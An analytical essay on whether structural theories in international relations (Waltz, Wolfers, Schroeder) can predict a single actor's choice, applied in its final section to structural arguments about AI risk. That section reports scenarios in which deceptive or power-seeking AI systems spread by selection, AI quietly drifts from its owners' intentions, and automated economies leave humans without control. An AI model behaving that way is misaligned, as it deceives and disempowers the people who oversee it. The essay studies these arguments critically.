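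*Forum* (Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues, 2020) collects essays by self-described neoclassical realists on what their approach had become. In it, Linde Desmaele takes up Waltz's phrase about state X and says she is confident that neoclassical realism helps explain what it did last Tuesday. She starts from imitation, which Waltz had illustrated without showing in detail how it works. A government that copies a rival's successful practice has to fit it into existing institutions, where many people have an interest in keeping things as they are. Officials may defend a department because their jobs depend on it, long after the original reason for it has gone. Leaders of powerful states can be especially reluctant to copy others because past success has convinced them of their own superiority.

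This account improves on Waltz's because it explains why similarly placed states copy the same practice at different speeds and with different results. It might explain why a reform took ten years, but explaining why it happened on a particular day would still require the details of that week.

Another contributor, Tudor Onea, compares the structure of world politics to the rules of soccer. A spectator needs the rules to understand a match but can't work out the score from them. He suggests that leaders plan their strategy in two steps, first considering their rivals, allies and likely responses, and then bargaining at home for the support they need. Liberal theorists, who explain foreign policy by the preferences of groups inside a country, expect those preferences to come first. Historians could investigate this disagreement, since records of internal discussions might show whether leaders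 settled on a goal before they bargained over it at home.

Much of this work began as an attempt to explain why states sometimes fail to respond to outside pressure as they should. Identifying such a mistake requires a standard for the correct response. Alexander Reichwein explains in the same collection that neoclassical realists usually take this standard from a neorealist theory such as Waltz's or Mearsheimer's. Germany's restraint in 1905 looks like a mistake by Mearsheimer's standard, so a researcher would search for its cause inside Germany, but by a defensive standard it was a sensible policy and there may be nothing to explain.

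### The ad hoc objection

Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, accused defensive and neoclassical realists of saving realism by making it less determinate, less coherent and harder to distinguish from its rivals. In their view, a distinctively realist theory must assume that actors are unitary and rational and live under anarchy, that their preferences are fixed and in conflict, and that the results of their bargaining depend on material resources, such as armies and wealth.

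Legro and Moravcsik conclude from these assumptions that states in a similar strategic situation will extract a similar proportion of their domestic resources. Zakaria denies this, arguing that a weak central government kept the United States from using its wealth. Legro and Moravcsik do not object to explanations of this type, but they complain that researchers present the evidence for them as a success for realism when it supports liberal theories or theories about beliefs. If realism assumes only anarchy and rationality, it can accommodate nearly any behaviour, and its successes are no longer much evidence of whether power matters.

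A related problem is that a researcher who can choose among many internal causes will always find one that fits. Wivel (2005), in *Explaining why state X made a certain move last Tuesday*, identifies two basic challenges for realists who want to explain foreign policy. One is to combine structural and other factors without producing "a collection of ad hoc arguments". The other is to keep power as a material cause while recognizing that policymakers can act only on their interpretation of it.

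A model by Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell, which Nicholas Kitchen describes in the collection, illustrates the ad hoc problem. It contains four kinds of internal cause: leaders' images of the world, strategic culture, relations between state and society, and domestic institutions. Each can affect how a state perceives its situation, makes a decision and carries it out, which gives twelve combinations of cause and stage. Suppose one of two similarly placed states goes to war and the other doesn't. If none of the combinations really explains the difference, but each has an independent 50% chance of appearing to, the probability that at least one will appear to explain it is 4,095 in 4,096.

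Some neoclassical realists reply that a good explanation matters more than loyalty to a school. Desmaele argues that the approach is coherent because it starts with anarchy and the pressures that result from it, and that structure can remain the primary cause even when domestic processes are added. Kitchen concedes that the model's long list of variables supports the critics, but he thinks a better theory could be more selective. He suggests, for instance, that lasting features of a country may explain more about international outcomes than individual leaders, who change often.

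Desmaele's reply answers the charge of incoherence better than the charge of arbitrariness, since a researcher can start from anarchy every time and still choose a convenient domestic cause afterwards. Researchers can avoid this by committing to a cause before looking at the case. For example, they could restate Zakaria's argument as a prediction that countries with weak central governments will expand abroad later than equally rich countries with strong ones. They could then test it in countries he didn't study, using measures of government strength that don't depend on foreign policy.

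Realists need the same discipline when they measure power. William Wohlforth, another neoclassical realist, warns, in a passage that Rose quotes, against inferring the balance of power from outcomes and then using it to explain them. A researcher who decides that Germany must have been weak in 1905 because it didn't attack can make relative power seem to explain any decision.

### Words and facts

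Much of the dispute so far has been about labels. Zakaria's account of the United States would be an analysis in Waltz's terms, neoclassical realism in Rose's, and a liberal theory by Legro and Moravcsik's definitions. All of them could accept that a weak executive delayed American expansion, and the label would not change anyone's prediction about a similar country.

The argument over whether realism is a foreign-policy approach is also partly about labels. Stephen Walt has called it one, and a post on Duck of Minerva replies that this cannot be reconciled with the theory of Waltz, who rejected the description. A version of realism that considers leaders and their perceptions is a different theory from Waltz's, but that difference doesn't show whether it is true.

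Legro and Moravcsik deny that their complaint is a "semantic quibble". They argue that misleading labels have led realists to test their explanations mainly against Waltz's theory, when they should also have tested them against liberal and other explanations. This is a reasonable complaint about research practice. A scholar who shows that weak government explains the American case better than relative power alone should then ask whether another domestic cause, such as voters' lack of interest in colonies, explains it better still, and calling the result realist makes it easy to skip that step.

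Scholars disagree less than they once did about whether internal politics matters. Kaarbo's *The Domestic and Decisionmaking Turn in IR Theory* describes how, over 25 years, the major theories of international relations came to include domestic politics and decision-making. But scholars still disagree about whether anyone can formulate general rules for their effects. Neoclassical realists think it is possible, and some have tried. Waltz allowed that someone might one day unite internal and external politics in a single theory, but he thought nobody had yet suggested how.

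The other substantive disagreement is about how strong outside pressure usually is. Mearsheimer would expect a rising country with a weak central government to expand when its relative power gives it a good opportunity, whereas Zakaria would expect a delay. They could both be right about different countries, because pressure is stronger in some situations than in others. Waltz thought outside pressure seldom dominates, but his essay includes no count of cases to support this.

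## When is outside pressure strong enough to predict one actor's choice?

Waltz gave no test for recognising the rare situations in which outside pressure dominates. Arnold Wolfers, a Swiss-American scholar of international politics, had described a clear example decades earlier. In an essay reprinted in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962), he imagines people of very different character inside a house that is on fire. Almost all of them will run for the exits. They all want to live and can all see the danger, so we would need a psychological explanation only for someone who stayed behind.

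Wolfers then supposes that the house is only overheated. One person may open a window, another may complain and a third may not care. An observer has to know each person well to predict what they will do. The people and the house are the same in both versions, so how much character matters depends on how bad the situation is.

Even in a fire, people rush out only because they want to survive. The prediction is also fairly coarse. We can expect a man on the second floor to try to get out, but we can't predict which staircase he will take or whether he will stop to wake his neighbour.

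### Single exits

Spiro Latsis, a philosopher of economics, made a similar distinction in *Situational Determinism in Economics* (1972). In a "single-exit" situation, such as that of Waltz's wheat farmer, objective conditions like costs, demand and the number of competitors leave anyone even roughly rational with only one obvious course of action. In a "multiple-exit" situation, such as that of the few sellers in an oligopoly, several courses are defensible.

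Latsis complained that economists had used the single-exit method for markets with several exits, and his complaint applies to political science too. If a theory predicts a single choice for an actor who has several reasonable options, someone must have added an assumption about that actor, perhaps without noticing. Waltz compared great powers to firms in an oligopoly, which may leave them more options than he wanted. In *Theories of International Relations*, Jervis reports Jack Donnelly's argument that such firms try to cooperate, so the analogy points away from conflict.

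Debra Satz and John Ferejohn reached a related conclusion in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). Rational-choice explanations assume that people pursue their goals consistently and efficiently, which psychologists have often found to be false. Satz and Ferejohn argue that these explanations still work well where constraints are tight, because the constraints account for most of the behaviour and the theory doesn't have to describe anyone's mind correctly. This is why economists have had more success explaining firms than shoppers. Competition ruins firms that ignore their costs, while shoppers can buy on a whim with little consequence. Political parties are likewise easier to predict than voters, because parties lose office if they ignore public opinion, while voters lose almost nothing by ignoring party programmes.

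A made-up calculation shows how quickly a prediction can weaken as pressure becomes less certain and less immediate. Suppose many governments are deciding whether to build a weapon. Each places a value from 0 to 10 on not building it, with all values equally common. A government holds back if this value is greater than what it would lose by holding back.

If holding back brings a certain and immediate loss of 20, every government builds the weapon, and we can predict this without knowing how much any of them values restraint. Now suppose the same loss has only a 50 percent chance of happening, ten years from now, and governments discount future losses by 10 percent a year. The loss then counts for about 3.5 in their decision (20 × 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰), and roughly 65 percent of them hold back. Although the possible loss is still 20, the best guess about any particular government is now that it will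 hold back, and that guess will be wrong about a third of the time.

### Japan, Germany and the bomb

Despite his warnings about state X, Waltz sometimes made forecasts about named countries. In his 1993 article *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, he suggested that Japan, China, and either Germany or a West European state might become great powers within ten to twenty years. He asked how long Japan and Germany could live alongside nuclear states without acquiring nuclear weapons themselves. He expected their inhibitions, which dated from the Second World War, to fade as the generations that remembered the war died. He thought both were all the more likely to acquire nuclear weapons because they could do so easily.

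In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz reused several pages of this article. He argued that a country with a great power's economy has worldwide interests and is vulnerable if other states have weapons that it lacks. In the past, such countries had become great powers whether they wanted to or not, so he called the choice not to become one "a structural anomaly", which a country would find hard to sustain. He added that Japan had particular reasons to worry, including China's rising military budget, North Korea's nuclear programme, territorial disputes with China and Russia, and doubts about American protection. His sentence about fading inhibitions now mentioned only Japan.

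Neither country has built nuclear weapons. Germany had renounced them again in the 1990 treaty that settled its reunification, and it has kept that commitment. Japan's restraint is more informative because some of the pressures Waltz listed have grown. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and China's arsenal is now several times larger than it was in 2000.

In *Waltz Responds*, part of a later debate, Waltz recalled that President Kennedy had speculated in 1963 that fifteen to twenty countries might be able to deploy nuclear weapons by 1975. Waltz counted only nine nuclear states when he wrote, and explained that most countries feel secure enough without such weapons.

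This explanation is plausible for Japan, which the United States has promised to defend. In the 2000 article, Waltz reported that Japanese officials had indicated that Japan would build nuclear weapons if it stopped trusting that promise. This conditional forecast hasn't been proved wrong, since Japan still relies on the United States. But whether Japan keeps trusting the promise depends largely on decisions in Washington, which Waltz's theory doesn't predict. His expectation about fading memories did not depend on the American promise, and it has done badly, since most Japanese people alive today were born after 1945 and Japan still has no nuclear weapons.

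Latsis's distinction helps explain why. Japan could build nuclear weapons, rely on the United States, or stay unarmed while keeping the ability to build them quickly. Waltz quoted a secret 1969 report in which Japan's foreign ministry proposed keeping the economic and technical potential for nuclear weapons. He also praised the policy of remaining "months or moments" away from a nuclear force, because it protected Japan without unduly alarming its neighbours. Since he saw the advantages of this option, he had less reason to expect Japan to give it up.

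The outside pressures on Japan also pointed in different directions, unlike those in Wolfers's house, where every threat pushes the occupants towards the door. Building the bomb would have meant leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, frightening China and South Korea, and probably quarrelling with the United States. An analyst who looks only at Japan's dangerous neighbours will predict a bomb, while one who looks only at its dependence on the United States will predict restraint. Either could claim a success for structural reasoning afterwards, so the analyst has to weigh these pressures before the outcome is known.

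Waltz's expectation that Japan would also enlarge its conventional forces has held up better. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Japan's government decided to raise defence spending to 2 percent of national income by 2027, after decades at about 1 percent. Germany created a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces that year. Both decisions came long after 1993, and the invasion seems to have influenced Germany's decision more than the gradual changes in power that Waltz emphasised did.

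Waltz's nuclear forecast could still come true. Great Decisions (2026) lists a new round of nuclear proliferation as a possible result of other governments reassessing American policy. If Japan built a bomb for this reason, Waltz would have been right about what it does without a reliable protector, but his theory would not have predicted when Japan would lose that protector.

### Balancing against the United States

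The Soviet Union's collapse left the United States without an equal. In 1993 Waltz expected other powers, alone or together, to bring American power back into balance. By 2000 he believed this had begun, and wrote that a world of several great powers was "developing before our eyes". He named as candidates the European Union or a German-led coalition, then China and Japan, and in the more distant future Russia.

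China has come closest to what Waltz expected. He thought it would become a great power without trying very hard, provided it stayed united and competently governed. *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (Toft, 2025) describes declining American dominance and a new order with the United States and China as its two poles. On this reading, Waltz was right that American dominance would not last but wrong to expect several great powers. The European Union still decides foreign policy and defence by consensus, and Japan remains an American ally.

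China's rise doesn't show that Waltz's mechanism worked, however. A balance can form because states fear the strongest power and respond to it, or because one country's economy has grown quickly for unrelated reasons. China's market reforms began in 1978, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower and China's relations with Washington were improving, so they can hardly have been a response to American dominance in the 1990s. China's military spending since then looks much more like balancing, because American forces near its coast and American support for Taiwan give it an obvious reason to arm.

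The behaviour of the other candidates is harder for Waltz to explain. Japan has stayed with the stronger side instead of joining the weaker one, which makes sense if distance and apparent hostility matter as much as total power. Waltz explained Europe's inaction by its lack of organisation and collective will. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on conditions inside Europe, so his theory alone didn't predict whether Europe would balance.

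In the 2000 article, Waltz wrote that his theory predicts a broken balance will return one day but "cannot say when", because the date depends on how governments respond to pressure. He also gave a structural reason for the delay. After the wars against Napoleon and the two world wars, enough great powers remained to form a new balance fairly easily, whereas the end of the Cold War left only one. He wrote that a new balance would seem to come slowly to people living through it and quickly to historians.

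A long wait counts more heavily against this forecast if balances tend to return quickly. If a lost balance had a 3 percent chance of returning in any given year, there would be a 47 percent chance that it had still not returned after 25 years, so a wait that long would be only weak evidence against the forecast. If the chance were 10 percent a year, the probability of waiting that long would be only about 7 percent. Waltz's forecast that new great powers would emerge in ten to twenty years was better than his later "one day", because readers could check it. By 2013, China had a strong claim to great-power rank, but Japan and Germany lacked the military forces to support one.

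### NATO's numbered years

Waltz also predicted the end of NATO, which the United States, Canada and ten European states formed in 1949, chiefly against the Soviet Union. An alliance should lose its purpose without an enemy, and he wrote in 1993 that NATO's days were not numbered, "but its years are". NATO instead grew from 16 members to 32, including Finland in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

Waltz had expected NATO to disappear, and in 2000 he claimed that events had borne him out "in a basic sense". He argued that NATO was no longer a guarantee against anyone in particular, and that in July 1990 its main European members had announced large cuts in their forces without waiting for a common plan. This is a weak defence, because the alliance still existed. He was more persuasive when he admitted the error and explained that NATO survived mainly because the United States wanted it to. He thought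 he had underestimated "America's folly" rather than misunderstood international politics.

Waltz traced the decision to expand NATO to causes inside the United States. President Clinton needed to look effective in foreign policy and gave major speeches on expansion in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which had many voters of East European descent. Arms manufacturers hoped to sell weapons to the new members, and some officials sincerely wanted to strengthen young democracies. Waltz argued that a country with no equal can act on such motives because it has little to fear in the short run. The constant Soviet threat had kept American policy steady, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, policy became "capricious". The United States stayed out of the war in Bosnia, for example, until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election.

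This explanation fits Wolfers's analogy, in which people's characters begin to matter once the fire is out. But it weakens the claim that Waltz could predict outcomes without predicting choices. NATO's survival involved many states, and by Waltz's own account it depended mainly on one state's choice. When one actor is powerful enough to decide an outcome, a theory has to predict that actor's choice to predict the outcome.

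*Why NATO Endures* explains NATO's survival by its members' form of government. It mainly contrasts NATO with alliances before 1939, whose members often feared their partners as much as their enemies. NATO's members are almost all democracies and encourage each other to grow stronger, which gives the alliance "hidden strengths". This would explain why European governments also wanted to keep NATO, which Waltz's emphasis on American wishes tends to obscure. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since given NATO an obvious adversary again, so its survival today is compatible with Waltz's original reasoning. His theory does a poor job of explaining why NATO survived between the Soviet collapse and the return of a Russian threat.

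### Three centuries of European states

A few forecasts by one scholar are a small sample, but Paul Schroeder reviewed about three hundred years of European politics in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994). He found that states facing a threat often did something other than balance. Some hid, for example by declaring neutrality and hoping the danger would pass. Others joined the stronger side, which political scientists call *bandwagoning*. Still others tried to rise above the conflict through law or a general agreement, which Schroeder called *transcending*.

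His cases suggest why. Between 1600 and 1713, most states did not balance against France because they knew they could not fight it on equal terms. During a 1785 crisis in the Holy Roman Empire, some of the smallest German states appealed to international law and tried to form a union because they could not stop Austria or Prussia by force. When Peter the Great of Russia defeated Sweden, smaller powers joined him mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire.

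Colin Elman accepted that this evidence was a problem for Waltz's prediction about balances, but he and his co-author Miriam Fendius Elman denied that it refuted neorealism. In a 1995 exchange of letters with Schroeder, the Elmans pointed out that almost every government in these cases was reacting to its outside situation. A small state that hides from a powerful neighbour, for example, is responding to its own weakness. They found only one case in which domestic influences had clearly guided policy, England's entry into the Nine Years War against France. They also noted that some neorealists, such as Robert Gilpin, expect long periods in which one state dominates and weaker states think a challenge is hopeless. Waltz's own theory allows for great powers that wait for one another to act.

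Schroeder answered that this defence made neorealism impossible to refute and useless to historians. If the theory defines states as self-interested bodies that respond to one another, anything they do will fit it.

The Elmans have a fair reply to part of this, since a state that valued its neighbours' security as highly as its own would count against their version of neorealism. Schroeder thought no such state could exist. But his complaint is hard to answer if the aim is to predict what a named state will do. If hiding, bandwagoning and balancing are all reasonable responses to a threat, knowing about the threat doesn't tell us which one to expect. In the Elmans' cases, governments under outside pressure still had several options.

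Waltz later took a similar position. In the 2000 article he called it a "numerical fallacy" to reject his theory because states bandwagon more often than they balance. He expected only a strong tendency among major states to balance "when they have to". This is a reasonable claim about outcomes, but it weakens any forecast about one state. "When they have to" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether the state balanced in the end.

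At the end of their letter, the Elmans more usefully suggested looking for the conditions under which outside pressure explains more than domestic causes do.

### The copying of mass armies

The political scientist João Resende-Santos compared states under more and less outside pressure in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007). He asked why Chile, Argentina and Brazil, all far from Europe, remodelled their armies on the Prussian system of conscription, professional officers and a general staff, and why they did so at different speeds.

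Chile began copying the German army in 1885, when it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to train its troops. It had just won a war against Peru and Bolivia and expected them to want revenge. Argentina had a border dispute with Chile in the Andes that nearly led to war around the turn of the century. Argentina brought in German instructors for a new war academy in 1900 and introduced conscription in 1901. Brazil, which faced less immediate danger, passed a conscription law in 1908 but did not hold its first draft lottery until 1916. Resende-Santos concluded that states copied sooner and more thoroughly when they faced a greater foreign threat.

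This is better evidence for Waltz's account of imitation than the Prussian staff alone, because a researcher can measure the threat by recent wars and disputed borders without looking at what the armies did next. The three countries had different domestic politics, yet all moved in the same direction. Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Army officers wanted the new equipment and status for themselves, and some politicians saw conscription as a way to turn immigrants and poor farmers into loyal citizens.

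Peru lost its war with Chile in 1883 and had strong reason to reform its army, but it waited until 1896 and then hired French officers, although Germany had defeated France. Chile had already hired German officers. One might have predicted from the threat of a dangerous neighbour that Peru would import a European military model, but not which one or that it would take thirteen years.

Chile and Argentina were also in a very different position from Japan after 1945. They had no powerful protector to make a large army unnecessary, they bordered their rivals, and a war could have come within a few years. They still had choices, but keeping an army much weaker than a neighbour's was unattractive.

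### When structure predicts a choice

The cases suggest five conditions to check before predicting what a particular actor will do. The prediction weakens as more of them fail, and the complete failure of one may be enough to make it unreliable.

- Restraint is very costly. The cost has to exceed whatever the actor might gain by holding back, including domestic support and a clear conscience. A dominant state often fails this test because it can afford mistakes that would ruin a weaker one.
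- Punishment is quick. Waltz recalls that the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said his party would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament against Germany. Voters could have punished him sooner than Hitler could.
- The pressure is plain to the actor. Jervis notes that realists took both sides on whether the Vietnam War was necessary, although they all analysed it in terms of power and the national interest. A cabinet can hardly be expected to see one obvious answer where specialists who share a theory see two.
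- Few options are open. The count should include half-measures, such as delay, dependence on an ally, or Japan's policy of keeping the ability to build a bomb. Analysts easily overlook these when they think of a decision as a choice between yes and no.
- The actor's goals are known. In one of Schroeder's cases, Austria cared more about expanding to the southeast at the Ottoman Empire's expense than about balancing against France. An observer who assumed that Austria's main aim was to contain the strongest state in Europe would have expected the wrong policy, even with perfect information about everyone's armies.

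## What do structural arguments about AI risk claim, and about whom?

Someone who says that competition makes AI dangerous may mean only that a bad outcome is likely, or also that a particular company will help to bring it about. Writers on AI risk don't always separate the two claims. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, tried to leave particular companies out of the explanation in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He described futures in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause.

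### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

Critch defines a *robust agent-agnostic process* as one that involves many actors and tends to end the same way whoever performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the route, but the person in front can change. Critch adds that it may be easier to change the whole group's plans than to keep one member away from the restaurant.

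His main story about AI starts with software that helps managers run companies. The software ends up doing most of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, and the others automate more and more. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and people go along with it because goods are cheap. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

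He then gives one version in which the software replaces engineers before managers, and another in which the banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production at every step. Critch calls this pressure a control loop, something that corrects deviations as a thermostat does. He argues that by finding such loops we can predict "certain features of the future", such as the replacement of people by machines, "without knowing the particular details".

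So far this is a theory of outcomes. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch with the concept, was explicit about its limits when he wrote that it makes more sense to look at "the structure of the market as a whole" than at what "particular firms may or may not do".

Critch is less strict about AI developers. He gives a race to the bottom on safety as an example of such a process, because "if any company tries to hold on to their safety standards they fall behind". This claim applies to every company, but Critch is describing what happens to a company that keeps its standards, so a company could still choose to fall behind rather than lower them. Similarly, in the story about banks, countries with strict rules "end up loosening their regulatory stance, or fall behind in significance", and we would need to know a government's priorities to predict which. Critch also immediately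 qualifies the claim about companies, noting that some industries have raced to the top or the middle.

What an outcome implies about one member of a group depends on how many members it requires, as with states that balance. The walk to the restaurant involves nearly everyone in the group, but the automated economy requires only enough companies to automate, so we couldn't infer from it whether a particular company refused.

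A LessWrong reviewer recommends the post to everyone they mentor but doubted one of its assumptions. Almost all the stories assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, but big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may object to automation. Waltz made a similar point when he contrasted wheat farmers with the few large firms in an oligopoly.

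### Would the owners lose control?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that competition explains why firms would produce and invest a great deal, but not why their owners would never see the proceeds. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, he argued, it would warn them of the approaching disaster and buy food and clean air once these became scarce. Critch answered that boards would tell their AI systems to check in less often, because checking slows a company down. Each board would wish the others weren't doing this, but they would fail to agree on a limit. Christiano thought that a system that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is badly *aligned*, meaning that it doesn't do what its owners intend.

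They also disagreed about the strength of the pressure. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95 percent of their income in a world where the average is 99 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third (10,000^(−0.04/0.99) ≈ 0.69), which makes his point stronger. Keeping people safe and comfortable might cost only a small part of a very rich economy, in which case a company or country could pay for it and fall only slightly behind its competitors.

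Critch replied that small advantages add up, and that anyone who wanted influence would copy or invest in the most ruthless competitors. Christiano asked why they would be worth copying, and the two didn't settle the question.

Carl Shulman, who also took part, doubted that it would be fatal if company boards failed to agree. A few governments hold most of the world's economic and military power, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If he is right, it matters who does what, because a handful of governments could stop the process. Critch estimated a 10 percent or greater chance that, this century, rival cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out. He didn't claim that this was inevitable.

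In the same discussion, Critch did use structure to predict what a few identifiable companies would do. Given how the economy and the industry are organised, he couldn't see trillion-dollar technology companies giving up on making their AI systems obey them. This is reasonable, because a company wants control of its own products whatever its leaders believe about safety. The case resembles Wolfers's burning house, where one course of action suits almost everyone. Whether a company will lower its safety standards is harder to predict, because it could instead delay, spend more on safety or lobby for rules that bind its rivals.

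### Races and natural selection

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside treat an AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, organisational failures and AI systems that escape control. They describe the race as a collective action problem. Every company or military might be safer if all of them slowed down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. Good intentions then make little difference, since careless developers can take customers and money from careful ones.

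The historical examples in structural arguments about AI risk concern named companies. Ford developed the Pinto in about two years to compete with imported cars, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out the 737 Max to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Competition plausibly explains why Boeing wanted a more efficient aircraft quickly. But Airbus faced the same competition, and its updated model has had no comparable disaster. The companies' positions differed somewhat, because Boeing was updating a 1960s design that sat close to the ground, and the new model's larger engines changed how it handled. Still, Boeing chose to let the software that compensated for this rely on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Competition made a hurried redesign likely, but it doesn't explain that choice.

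Hendrycks's second argument, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), doesn't require any company to choose badly. He starts from three conditions for evolution: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants leave more copies than others. AI systems can meet all three, because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that few people use. He concludes that "the most successful AI agents will likely have undesirable traits", such as skill at deceiving people or gaining power.

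Selection could work better here than in Waltz's theory, since companies replace AI systems often, while great powers rarely disappear. How quickly it works depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose 1 percent of the AI systems in use are deceptive, and the ratio of deceptive to honest systems rises 10 percent each time companies replace their software. Deceptive systems would become the majority after 49 replacements. If the ratio rose 1 percent each time, it would take 462, which would give people much more time to notice and respond.

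People also do much of the selecting. Customers who discover that a product deceives them may stop using it, so deception could be a disadvantage where it is easy to detect. Hendrycks's conclusion is about which systems become most common, so we can't infer from it what a particular developer will build or which system a particular customer will buy.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that companies sometimes race to the bottom on safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which leaves military AI aside, they argue that such races are common across industries, that governments know how to deal with them through regulation, and that their severity varies between sectors.

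Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example, because safer companies seem to have done better there. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after the death in Tempe. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. So competition can reward caution too, and an analyst has to find out whether it does in a given case before predicting anything about a company. The example favours their argument, though, because a car crash is easy to see and to trace to one company. Harm from a chatbot or a leaked model may be harder to see or trace.

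### Dangers that don't need a race

Some writers think AI companies could fail even without a reckless rival. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) borrows its main idea from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She found that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the rocket's seals as normal because earlier launches had survived it. The paper argues that organisations building AI "may be structurally predisposed to drift toward failure" and could do so while completing every safety process, because the drift happens through those processes.

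Despite the word "structurally", this is an actor-level cause, because it lies in an organisation's own habits. It applies to a named company more directly than Critch's argument does, because if all such organisations tend to drift, we should suspect that any one of them is drifting. But the evidence comes from three technological disasters. A sample made up of disasters can't show how often drift leads to one, because it omits the organisations that drifted without serious harm or corrected themselves in time.

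Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a much slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work, people lose much of their leverage even if they keep the right to vote and no machine rebels. Similarly, many political scientists think governments that live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. Losses in one area could also cause losses in another, for example if highly automated companies used their wealth to influence politics.

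Nobody has to want this result, and it could happen even if some employers kept all their staff, so the argument gives little guidance about any one employer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment when the paper appeared that such a decline is implausible if developers find a cheap way to make AI systems do what their designers intend. This was essentially Christiano's objection to Critch. Greenblatt worried more about a few people using AI to seize power, in which case it would matter a great deal who they were. His objection is more reassuring for people who own AI systems or company shares than for people whose influence comes from their work.

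Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural dangers into antecedent structural causes, antecedent system causes and harmful feedback loops. The first two correspond roughly to the two causal directions Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced, from society to AI and from AI to society. In a feedback loop, society and AI keep changing each other. Kilian thinks accidents and misuse are partly products of this larger system, and he proposes that researchers map, simulate and play out its dynamics. Because he expects "profound and often unpredictable shifts", his classification is more useful for finding causes than for forecasting a company's next decision.

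| Argument | Result to explain | Mechanism | What makes little difference | What follows about a named actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch on agent-agnostic processes | Humans lose control of the economy and die out | Competition rewards faster, more automated production | Who automates first, and which jobs go first | It will pay a price for restraint, but may accept it |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside on races | Companies and militaries take too much risk | Whoever slows down alone loses ground | Leaders' good intentions | Pressure to hurry, but no particular shortcut |
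| Hendrycks on natural selection | Deceptive or power-seeking AI systems become common | Some systems spread more than others | Whether any developer wants such systems | Almost nothing about one developer or customer |
| *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* | AI organisations drift towards failure | People inside them come to accept warning signs | How capable the AI is, and whether anyone is malicious | A reason to suspect drift, but not a date or a disaster |
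| Kulveit and colleagues on disempowerment | People lose influence over society | Institutions no longer need human work | Whether any AI system seizes power | Very little |
| Kilian on types of structural risk | Accidents, misuse and social disruption | Society and AI change each other | No specific claim | Nothing without further facts |

### Who is to blame for a structural risk?

David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks structure explains most of the danger. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) compares the risk of human extinction from AI to climate change. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He dislikes the word "accident" because it lets developers off too lightly when they "should have known better", and "misuse"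 because it suggests a villain. He expects reckless deployment, which he calls "the default for any technology with potential for significant externalities, absent regulation". An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it.

A default is a starting assumption about each developer, and it should change as soon as we learn something about that developer. Krueger also attributes recklessness to incentives while blaming developers for it, but blaming them would make little sense if incentives left them no real choice. He can reasonably say that incentives make recklessness common and that each reckless developer could still have done better, but then we can't predict what a given developer will do from incentives alone.

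Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Krueger that people can call something an "accident" and still blame someone for it, as they do with Boeing and the 737 Max crashes. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that without the word people would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives against caution. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, wanted to keep some version of the distinction because newcomers often assume that an AI catastrophe would require someone who wanted it.

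Two years later, Shah and colleagues described structural harms in their diagram of risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault". They said such risks are much harder for a developer to address, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. Their strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. This may be a sensible division of labour, but it shows why Krueger's question about blame matters. Developers who call a danger structural can treat it as mainly someone else's job, although their own decisions contribute to it.

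*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, avoids some of these problems by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk. Accidents can have structural causes too, so on this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. But one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. The post defines structural causes as incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned actors "more likely" to do harm. Fearon thought a theory of outcomes must imply this kind of tendency.

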